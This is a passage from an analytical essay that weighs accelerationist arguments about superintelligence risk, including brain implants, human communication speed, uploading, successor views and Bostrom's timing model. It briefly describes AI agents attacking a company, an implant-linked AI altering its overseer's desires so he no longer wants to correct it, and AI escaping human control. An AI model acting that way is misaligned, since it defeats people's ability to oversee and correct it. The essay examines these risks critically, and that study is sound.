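Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. The company announced 21 participants in January 2026 and had more than 30 by late November, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Musk had said in mid-2024 that it could reach more than 1,000 participants in 2026, according to Basenor's *Neuralink in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. In November, American regulators allowed the company to start its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device. The trial is for people with ALS, which gradually paralyses them.

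Such implants can transform a patient's life, but so far they mostly restore abilities that healthy people already have. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, has used one to speak almost every day for nearly two years, according to Nick and Harrell's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top typing speed of 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of the words wrong. Neuralink's participants have reached 40 words a minute, and the company hopes to raise this to 140, the speed of conversation, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

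Kurzweil's own dates put superintelligence before the merger. He expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029, sixteen years before his 2045 date for the merger, and he writes that a computer which reaches our level will "necessarily soar past it". Even if people merged with AI in stages during those years, they would first face superintelligence when the merger had barely begun.

Altman's dates raise the same difficulty, because he thought superintelligence was close while the company meant to connect us to it was still raising money. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*). Seven months later, according to *The Merge is a Business Plan* by the blogger dataojitori (2026), OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's own brain-interface company.

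If an accelerationist expects superintelligence in 2029, merging with AI would require implants that work for healthy people within about three years. If the number of Neuralink users doubled every year from 30, it would take fifteen years to reach about a million. The number may grow faster, since a robot inserts the electrodes, and perhaps a merger needs far fewer than a million people. But if only a few executives had implants, they might keep control of AI while everyone else lost control of both the executives and AI.

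### Who decides in a merged system

In October 2026, Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours with a man who had lost his speech. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* reports that he can now think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running Grok, the AI from Musk's company xAI, carries it out on his computer on its own. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) says this is a prototype tried with one person, and that the company has not published data on its speed or accuracy.

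The prototype is a great help to people who can't type, but it leaves them in the same position as anyone else who gives an agent an order. OpenAI's agents could have attacked Hugging Face just as easily if OpenAI's staff had thought their instructions instead of typing them.

If humans merged more closely with AI, control would depend on whether the human part could refuse. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why refusing gets harder as implants read more of the brain. A better implant might detect words that a person is reading silently, merely considering or deliberately holding back. He would then have to select and confirm the words he wants to say, which takes time. Software that acted on its best guess would be faster, but it might send an angry email he had decided not to send.

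The patient's confirmation could also become a formality. The system in Brown's report already uses a language model to predict what he meant. This is harmless when it corrects a typing error, but if the software drafted whole plans, he might approve them because they felt like his own ideas. Implants that stimulate the brain would add another danger, since an AI that could change its overseer's desires could stop him from wanting to correct it. Merger would then raise F instead of lowering it.

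Kurzweil expects that "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence will predominate". If our intelligence grew a billionfold, the brain we were born with would supply about a billionth of the total. That brain could still be in charge, but only if the nonbiological part followed its wishes. Ensuring that it does is the alignment problem, so an accelerationist who relies on merger still needs a reason to think that G is low.

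### How fast people can communicate

Musk hopes that implants will let people communicate much faster than they can by typing or speaking. According to Fortune (2024), he wanted someone like Stephen Hawking to be able to communicate "faster than a speed typist or auctioneer". Faster communication would make people better partners for AI only if their bodies are what slows them down.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister find that very different kinds of human behaviour run at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. One of their examples is an advanced typist, who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Meister told The Transmitter that such a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Ten yes-or-no questions can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities,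 so the typist transmits about 10 bits in that second.

Estimates of how fast speech conveys information depend on what researchers count. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a rate of about 39 bits a second across 17 languages, with speakers of faster languages conveying less information per syllable. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, measured about 13 bits a second in conversational English. Their figure is lower because they subtracted what a listener could have guessed from context.

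| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Healthy person using a computer mouse | 8–10 |
| Skilled typing | About 10 |
| Neuralink's record, October 2026 | 11.32 |
| Conversation, allowing for context | About 13 |
| Speech, without allowing for conversational context | About 39 |
| Information reaching the brain from the senses | About 1,000,000,000 |

People express themselves at tens of bits a second at most, while their senses take in about a billion, though these rates don't all measure the same thing. Meister told Scientific American that even if Musk connected his brain to a computer, he could communicate with it no faster than by telephone.

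The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the 10-bit figure leaves out the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He told the New York Times that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight" (Zimmer 2024). The conscious rate matters more for controlling AI, because reviewing an AI's plan for a power grid, for example, is a conscious task.

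Companies that make implants have a different objection. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* argues for devices that collect far more data than a person can express, because the extra data can help software work out what a patient is trying to say. The company reports more than 200 bits a second for its own implant, but this measures how much the device can decode, and Paradromics warns readers not to expect the result to carry over directly to other uses. Matt Angle, who runs the company, puts the bottleneck in perception and behaviour below 50 bits a second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

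Jiang doesn't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas in the brain that the body can't express. Existing measurements would miss it because they all depend on the body. A future implant might detect it, but an accelerationist who needs to be 99.4% sure can't assume that it exists.

### What the human part costs

The speed limit from the bottleneck reply also applies to a merged system. If the system has to do a share *h* of its work at human speed, it can work at most 1/*h* times as fast as people do now. If *h* is 0.05, for example, it can work at most 20 times as fast.

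A project might take people 100 hours, five of which they spend on decisions they want to keep making themselves. If an AI did the other 95 hours of work instantly, the project would still take five hours. A rival AI that worked 1,000 times as fast as people, with no human involvement, would finish in six minutes.

An implant that let people make these decisions at 39 bits a second instead of 10 would cut the five hours to about an hour and a quarter. Neuralink's record is a much smaller improvement, 13–42% above the normal range for a computer mouse. A gain of that size would raise the limit from 20 times to between 23 and 28.

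The merged system could also catch up by leaving more to the AI. To finish in twelve minutes, twice as long as its rival, it would have to cut the human part from five hours to about six minutes. In that time a person could choose the goal and perhaps reject the result, but check very little in between. Competition would therefore push people to give up most of their control, even if the system were still called a merger.

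The human part might still be worth waiting for if it improved the work. For some years, teams of people and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but modern programs gain little from a human partner, and a superintelligence would probably gain even less. People might still know best what they want, and customers might pay extra for a product that a human had approved.

Bottlenecks would also narrow the gap. Suppose half of a project's time goes on drug trials or construction that nobody can shorten. The merged system could then make the project at most about 1.8 times as fast, and the AI alone could make it twice as fast, which is only 10% faster than the merged system. The merger reply is therefore strongest if AI speeds things up much less than many accelerationists promise. Even then, a 10% advantage could matter over time, as it did in the earlier example of AI agents with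 weak restraints.

### Holding AI back, merging gradually or uploading

A defender can answer the objections about both timing and competition by proposing that people hold AI back until enhanced humans catch up. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November could work this way if regulators raised them only as human abilities improved. AI systems without a human part would have to obey the same limits, so the merged system wouldn't lose to them. Altman's 2017 essay also ended with a call for worldwide coordination. But this plan would deliberately slow AI, which accelerationists oppose.

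Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* favours speeding up the merger of people and machines instead. It warns that strict limits on AI would require an "unprecedented" degree of surveillance and coercion, and suspects that we will take the risk for now. An accelerationist can consistently adopt this position, but he then has to expect implants, which need surgery and years of trials, to improve faster than software. Neuralink's progress since 2024 gives little reason to expect that.

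Others expect the merger to be gradual. In the June 2025 essay that TechRadar quotes, Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly". A gradual merger would give people time to learn from mistakes, provided AI also improved slowly. If AI progress slowed on its own, nobody would need to restrain it, but the accelerationist would have to give up his forecast of superintelligence within years. If it didn't, a gradual merger would also require people to slow AI progress deliberately. A slow merger might also reduce the human share of the work from 5% to 1% and then to 0.1%, without anyone choosing to give up control.

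By May 2026 Altman was making a more modest promise, writing that OpenAI wanted to build tools that would "augment and elevate people". The Nation (2026) contrasts this statement with his 2017 essay. Such tools could be very useful, but they would remain separate from their users and so could still escape control.

Uploading, or running a person's mind as software, is the defender's best answer to the speed limit. Given powerful enough computers, an uploaded person might think 1,000 times as fast and would make five hours of decisions in 18 seconds. The merged system in the example would then finish in six minutes, like its rival. Once uploading worked, nobody would have to slow AI down for uploaded people to keep pace.

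But *Machines of Loving Grace* points out that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain. If people have to invent uploading themselves, they will probably need to delay superintelligence until they succeed. If they expect a superintelligence to invent it, they have to control that superintelligence without the help of uploading.

Speed alone might not be enough either. An upload of an ordinary engineer could do nearly three years of thinking in a day and still lose to an AI with better ideas. The upload could try to improve its own mind, but competition might then reward copies that removed their need for rest, their doubts or their affection for anyone outside the computer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers copying whole brains "obviously a bad idea", according to Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets*.

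### Whether an upload is a survivor

Kurzweil wants to recreate his father, who died in 1970, from 50 boxes of belongings, some DNA and other people's memories. He accepts that philosophers could deny that the result would be his father, but replies that it would be more like his father than his father would be if he had lived.

Two people can be alike without being the same person, as identical twins are. Suppose a scanner copies a woman's mind into a computer and leaves her unharmed. She and the copy remember the same childhood, but if she fell ill the next day, she would probably still be afraid to die. The philosopher Derek Parfit used similar cases to argue that we should care about whether our memories, intentions and character continue, rather than about identity. On his view, if she died, the copy might give her most of what she wants from survival. Others would say that she would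 be dead and someone else would have her memories.

An accelerationist can avoid some of this difficulty by imagining that doctors replace a brain one cell at a time, so that nobody wakes up next to a copy. But even if every upload were the same person as before, people who kept their bodies could lose control. Minds that thought 1,000 times as fast would govern them, leaving them little chance to overrule a decision before it took effect.

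Whether humans as a whole had lost control would then depend on whether uploads count as human. Narayanan gives all-silicon bodies a 5% chance. Perhaps he left them out of the doom figure he gave Shapira because he thinks the people would survive in them. If so, he needs a theory of survival such as Parfit's. An accelerationist who says instead that our successors need not be human is claiming that it wouldn't matter if people lost control, and has given up the claim that they will keep it.

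## The replies that accept the danger

People who say that our successors need not be human no longer have to argue about how large the risk is, and neither do people who think the risk is large but worth taking. Both groups could accept the sceptic's total of 0.18 from the earlier table and still want superintelligence as soon as possible, though for nearly opposite reasons. The first group thinks that intelligence, life or energy use in the universe matters whether or not humans are part of it, which is a kind of cosmic indifference. The second group cares about people and thinks those now alive have enough to gain to justify the risk.

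### Machines as successors

Nick Land's version is the bleakest. In his 1994 essay "Meltdown" he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He has also attacked the orthogonality thesis, arguing that an intelligence that improves itself will outcompete one that spends its time making paperclips, so only the pursuit of more intelligence will last. Looking after humans would be as much of a distraction as making paperclips, so this argument should not comfort anyone who hopes to survive, and Land doesn't claim that it should.

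Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was gentler. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as our descendants, and he later wrote that we should give them every advantage and bow out once we have nothing left to contribute. He hoped that people would have a comfortable retirement, funded by taxes on companies run by robots. But most parents who want their children to inherit the house don't want to be forced out of it early. Moravec's comparison supports handing over to machines that we have brought up well, at a time we choose, but not losing control by accident.

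Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, thinks succession from humans to AI is inevitable. He argues that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power. He suggests we regard the machines as our offspring and welcome them. But even if his forecast is right, it doesn't follow that we should welcome the result.

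### Verdon's argument from physics

Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, tried to ground a similar view in thermodynamics. A footnote in the founding notes by Beff Jezos and bayeslord credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but their main authority is the physicist Jeremy England. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to settle into forms that capture more of it and release it as heat.
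2. Life is such a form, and evolution favours living things that do this better.
3. Intelligence helps living things find energy, and markets do the same for a whole civilisation.
4. The universe therefore favours larger and more intelligent civilisations.
5. People should therefore speed up this process, whether the civilisations consist of humans or machines.

The physics starts from the fact that some events almost never run backwards. A rolling billiard ball slows down because friction turns its motion into heat in the cloth. For the film to run in reverse, the atoms of the cloth would have to push the ball back up to speed together. The physicist Gavin Crooks showed how unlikely this is:

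P(forward path) / P(reverse path) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

Here *Q* is the heat released along the path, *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is a constant. The more heat a process releases, the less likely it is to reverse.

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used this result to compare two possible futures, A and B, for the same collection of particles. In simplified form, their equation is:

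ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Δ(arrangements) + Δ(reversibility) + Δ(average heat) − Δ(fluctuations)

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. A future is more likely if the particles can produce it in more ways, if the barriers on the way there and back are low, and if reaching it reliably releases a lot of heat. England calls the tendency towards such heat-releasing forms "dissipative adaptation".

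The first step of Verdon's argument is therefore true only if the other terms are equal. A future that releases more heat can still be less likely if high barriers stand in the way. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) adds that a path that absorbs energy is more likely than its reverse, but not necessarily than a different path from the same starting point. England also cautioned, in a 2015 paper quoted by a reader commenting on *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, that his idea should seem "too simple" to be true because the reality is more complicated.

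That essay, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, finds no mistake in England's derivation but doubts that it predicts much about life. Its example is a tree and the soil around it, sealed off so that only radiation can pass. If the tree dies, the bare soil still absorbs sunlight and turns it into heat, so the heat term gives little reason to expect a tree there. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth but has no life. Whether life appears depends on chemical details that the equation does not specify.

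Verdon's fourth step has another problem. England's equation describes a system with an outside source of energy and surroundings that absorb its heat. The Earth is such a system, because it receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy, so the equation can't show what the universe as a whole favours.

### From a tendency to a duty

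Even if the physics worked, the last step would need another premise, that people should help along whatever the universe favours. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that we can't derive what ought to happen from facts about what does happen. For most of history, a large share of children died of natural causes before they grew up, and nobody thinks doctors were wrong to change that. A reader of Verdon's notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her body to nourish younger living things. The doctor could be right about how dead bodies nourish other life, but that wouldn't be a reason for her to die.

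If technological growth is inevitable, it is harder to explain why anyone has a duty to support it. Someone who falls out of an aeroplane doesn't need to decide whether to cooperate with gravity, and accelerationists would have nothing to do if growth were that certain. But e/acc supporters fear that people will slow growth down, and if people can do that, the laws of physics don't rule out that choice.

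Taken literally, a duty to turn useful energy into heat would also be a reason to set fire to the world's oil fields. Verdon could reply that he wants civilisations to grow for a very long time, and that burning everything now would prevent this. He does write in his notes of converting energy into "utility". But that word implies that some uses of energy are more worthwhile than others, which is a moral judgement that thermodynamics can't support.

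A defender could drop the claim of a duty and treat the argument as a warning that civilisations which refuse to grow will lose out to those that do. This may well be true, and it would give people a reason to want growth that helps their own civilisation last, but no reason to want a civilisation that replaces them.

Verdon would do better to say that intelligence and consciousness are good and that the universe should contain more of them. Many people would agree, and they could discuss the claim without knowing any thermodynamics. But he would then have to say what kind of successor would be good, and whether haste is likely to produce one.

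### What a successor would need

A machine civilisation might fill the galaxy with factories and telescopes while none of the machines felt anything. Bostrom has compared such a society to a Disneyland without children. If value depends on experience, this future would be worthless however much energy it used. Beff Jezos and bayeslord say "zombie" intelligence is no cause for worry, because conscious minds will outcompete it. They also suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.

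They give no evidence for either claim. Stockfish beats every human at chess without needing to be conscious, and a machine might not need to be conscious to run a company or an army either. If conscious experience used energy without improving a machine's decisions, competition would favour machines that lacked it. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so people might not discover that their successors lacked it until after the handover, if ever.

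A commenter on *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* reports that Verdon said a world with less consciousness would have less value. This gives him a reason to oppose an AI that killed everyone, at least if it was not conscious. It also means he doesn't really measure value by energy use, since an unconscious civilisation could use more energy than ours.

Consciousness isn't enough either. A machine might feel intense pleasure whenever it made a paperclip and destroy every other mind to make more of them. Some people would count all that pleasure as a success, but anyone who values curiosity, friendship or art would also require the successor to have worthwhile aims.

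Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, has thought harder about this than most defenders of succession. He wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life instead of us. He requires it to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities and new things to value. This standard is open to dispute, since an intelligence could meet it and still be cruel. But his position shows that someone can accept the end of human rule and still oppose acceleration. He doesn't expect a race between companies to produce a worthy successor by default, and he wants governments to coordinate so that people have time to learn what they are creating.

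The alignment problem thus returns in a different form. Suppose an uncontrolled superintelligence has a 50% chance of being conscious and, if it is, a 50% chance of having worthwhile aims. A supporter of succession then faces a 75% chance of failure by his own standards. He also has little reason to hurry. If intelligent life could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose only one part in 100 million of that time, and even a tiny improvement in the successor would outweigh the loss. The expected loss is greater if a war or a plague might end civilisation during the delay, but if that risk were 0.1% a year, it would total only about 1% over ten years.

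### The gamble for people now alive

People alive today have a much better reason to hurry, because they can't wait a billion years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during an operation but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that went well could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

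His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If all goes well, he supposes, everyone's yearly risk of death will fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

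(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. An accelerationist who relies on the bottleneck reply can't also assume the larger figure, since many people alive now would die before the cures reached them.

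Bostrom's *x* is the chance of extinction, not of losing control. He notes that misaligned superintelligence might leave people alive, so on his assumptions the tolerable chance of misalignment might be as high as 100%. That would make sense only if an uncontrolled AI also greatly extended the survivors' lives. Someone who values freedom as well as survival would set the limit lower.

The 97% is also an average over outcomes that few people regard as interchangeable. Bostrom notes that hardly anyone would accept a coin toss that either doubled the rest of their life or ended it immediately. Later versions of his model account for this by giving each additional year a little less weight than the one before. This makes waiting more attractive but doesn't overturn his general result.

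### How long to wait

People can also delay superintelligence while they make it safer. In his basic model, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The table shows the delay that maximises life expectancy in this model. Its figures come from the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

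| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if research barely reduces the risk, and it doesn't have to last long if research reduces the risk very quickly. The longest delays come when the starting risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate.

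A simpler example shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose people will live 1,000 years if all goes well, 1% of them die each year of delay, and a ten-year delay cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. Acting now gives 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 expected years. After ten years 90.4% of people are still alive, so waiting gives 0.904 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 814. Including the nine or ten years that people would live during the delay would make waiting look slightly better.

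The margin is small. If the delay cut the risk only to 12%, waiting would give 796 years, or about 805 counting the years lived during the delay. At 15%, acting now would clearly be better. An accelerationist and a pessimist could therefore disagree about the delay solely because one of them expected safety research to achieve more.

The mortality rate matters just as much. Bostrom's model uses 2.5% a year, the constant rate that gives people an average of 40 more years of life. At that rate, only 77.6% of people survive the delay, waiting gives 699 years instead of 814, and even a delay that removed the risk completely would not be worth it.

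But real death rates are not constant, since they are low for most people and rise steeply in old age. If 170,000 people die each day out of about 8.2 billion, the yearly rate is about 0.8%. It would rise somewhat as the people now alive grew older, but 1% is a better estimate than 2.5% for a ten-year delay. If Bostrom's formula uses 1%, and the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay grows from eight months to more than eight years. His basic model therefore overstates the harm of short delays.

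The best delay also differs from person to person. In the same example, a woman of 90 with a 15% chance of dying each year gets about 177 expected years by waiting, compared with 800 if superintelligence arrives now. Her great-grandson, whose yearly risk is 0.07%, gets about 894 by waiting. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, and he thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

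Bostrom recommends moving fast until engineers can test the actual system and then slowing down, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest once that testing is possible. In one of his schedules, the risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months after that point, but by less than a quarter over the next five years. With a starting risk of 20%, a 16-month pause would be worthwhile even at his higher death rate, giving about 866 expected years instead of 800.

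An accelerationist who opposes all deliberate slowing can therefore quote only half of this advice. Bostrom does share the fear that a badly designed pause would backfire. Work might move to military laboratories or less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Computers might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast when it ended. For such reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

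Readers can easily miss that qualification. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark headed his summary of the paper in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) with the message that superintelligence could extend lives, "so we should go for it". He added that slowing down near the end might make sense.

### Who counts and who decides

Bostrom counts only people already alive. In earlier work he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made future generations more likely to exist. Including those generations changes the answer. Suppose that 100 billion more people will each live 1,000 years if all goes well. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% then adds 10 trillion expected years of life. The people who die during a ten-year delay lose less than 2 trillion years, even at Bostrom's higher death rate.

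Someone who denies that we owe anything to people who may never exist can reject this calculation. But a commenter on LessWrong objected that an earlier generation reasoning as Bostrom does would have risked humanity's whole future for a slim chance of becoming immortal itself. Bostrom told a different critic in the same discussion that he doesn't claim his stance is correct, only that it may be part of a more complete view. Another commenter defended the stance by saying that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. That is surely true, but people can care more about their relatives and still care whether anyone is alive in the year 3000.

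In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He doesn't think every person on Earth has to agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a gamble. He doubts that most people would trade even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Nobody has shown that he is right, and a person with a fatal illness might well answer differently. But even if the gamble is worth taking, people should be asked first, just as a surgeon who is sure that an operation is worth the risk still has to ask the patient.

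The people who make the decision may also be unusually willing to take risks. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole. The model also implies that selfish actors who want to save their own lives should accept a higher risk. An ageing executive might therefore launch a system that his grandchildren would prefer to delay.

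### If someone else will build it anyway

Accelerationists often add that nobody can prevent superintelligence. Studio Dirt quotes an e/acc manifesto's claim that technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". This argument is about what to do, and it doesn't lower the risk. Suppose a rival's system would carry a 30% risk and a more careful company could first build one that carried 20%. The careful company might be right to go ahead, but people would still face a 20% risk. If the race made both companies careless, the risk could end up higher than either expected. Inevitability is also hard to reconcile with events in 2026, when leading developers paused work and governments discussed how to control it. A short pause by two companies shows that people can influence the pace, though it doesn't prove that the world could stop for decades.

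### What a speaker can tell the public

Either reply can answer the charge that an accelerationist is inconsistent. He can expect superintelligence in 2029, put the chance of losing control of it at 20%, and still want it built because he welcomes machine successors or hopes it will cure ageing in his mother's lifetime.

Someone who gives either reply can't use it to reassure anyone. A surgeon may tell a patient that an operation is worth a one-in-five chance of death, but he can't then call it safe. Similarly, an investor who defends AI in private as a gamble worth taking misleads voters if he tells them that only cranks worry about losing control, and he is less candid than Land, despite Land's bleakness.

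An accelerationist can consistently say that the risk is tiny and that he would accept it even if it weren't. But the second claim is a fallback and does not support the first, which still needs its own evidence. If he keeps switching to the fallback whenever someone asks for that evidence, listeners have good reason to think he would accept a 20% risk.

He also can't easily combine the two replies. Bostrom's case for speed depends on the lives of people alive now, but under cosmic indifference those people have no special importance and almost nothing is lost by waiting ten years. Someone who says both that humans don't matter in the long run and that every day of delay means 170,000 deaths has to decide whether those lives count.
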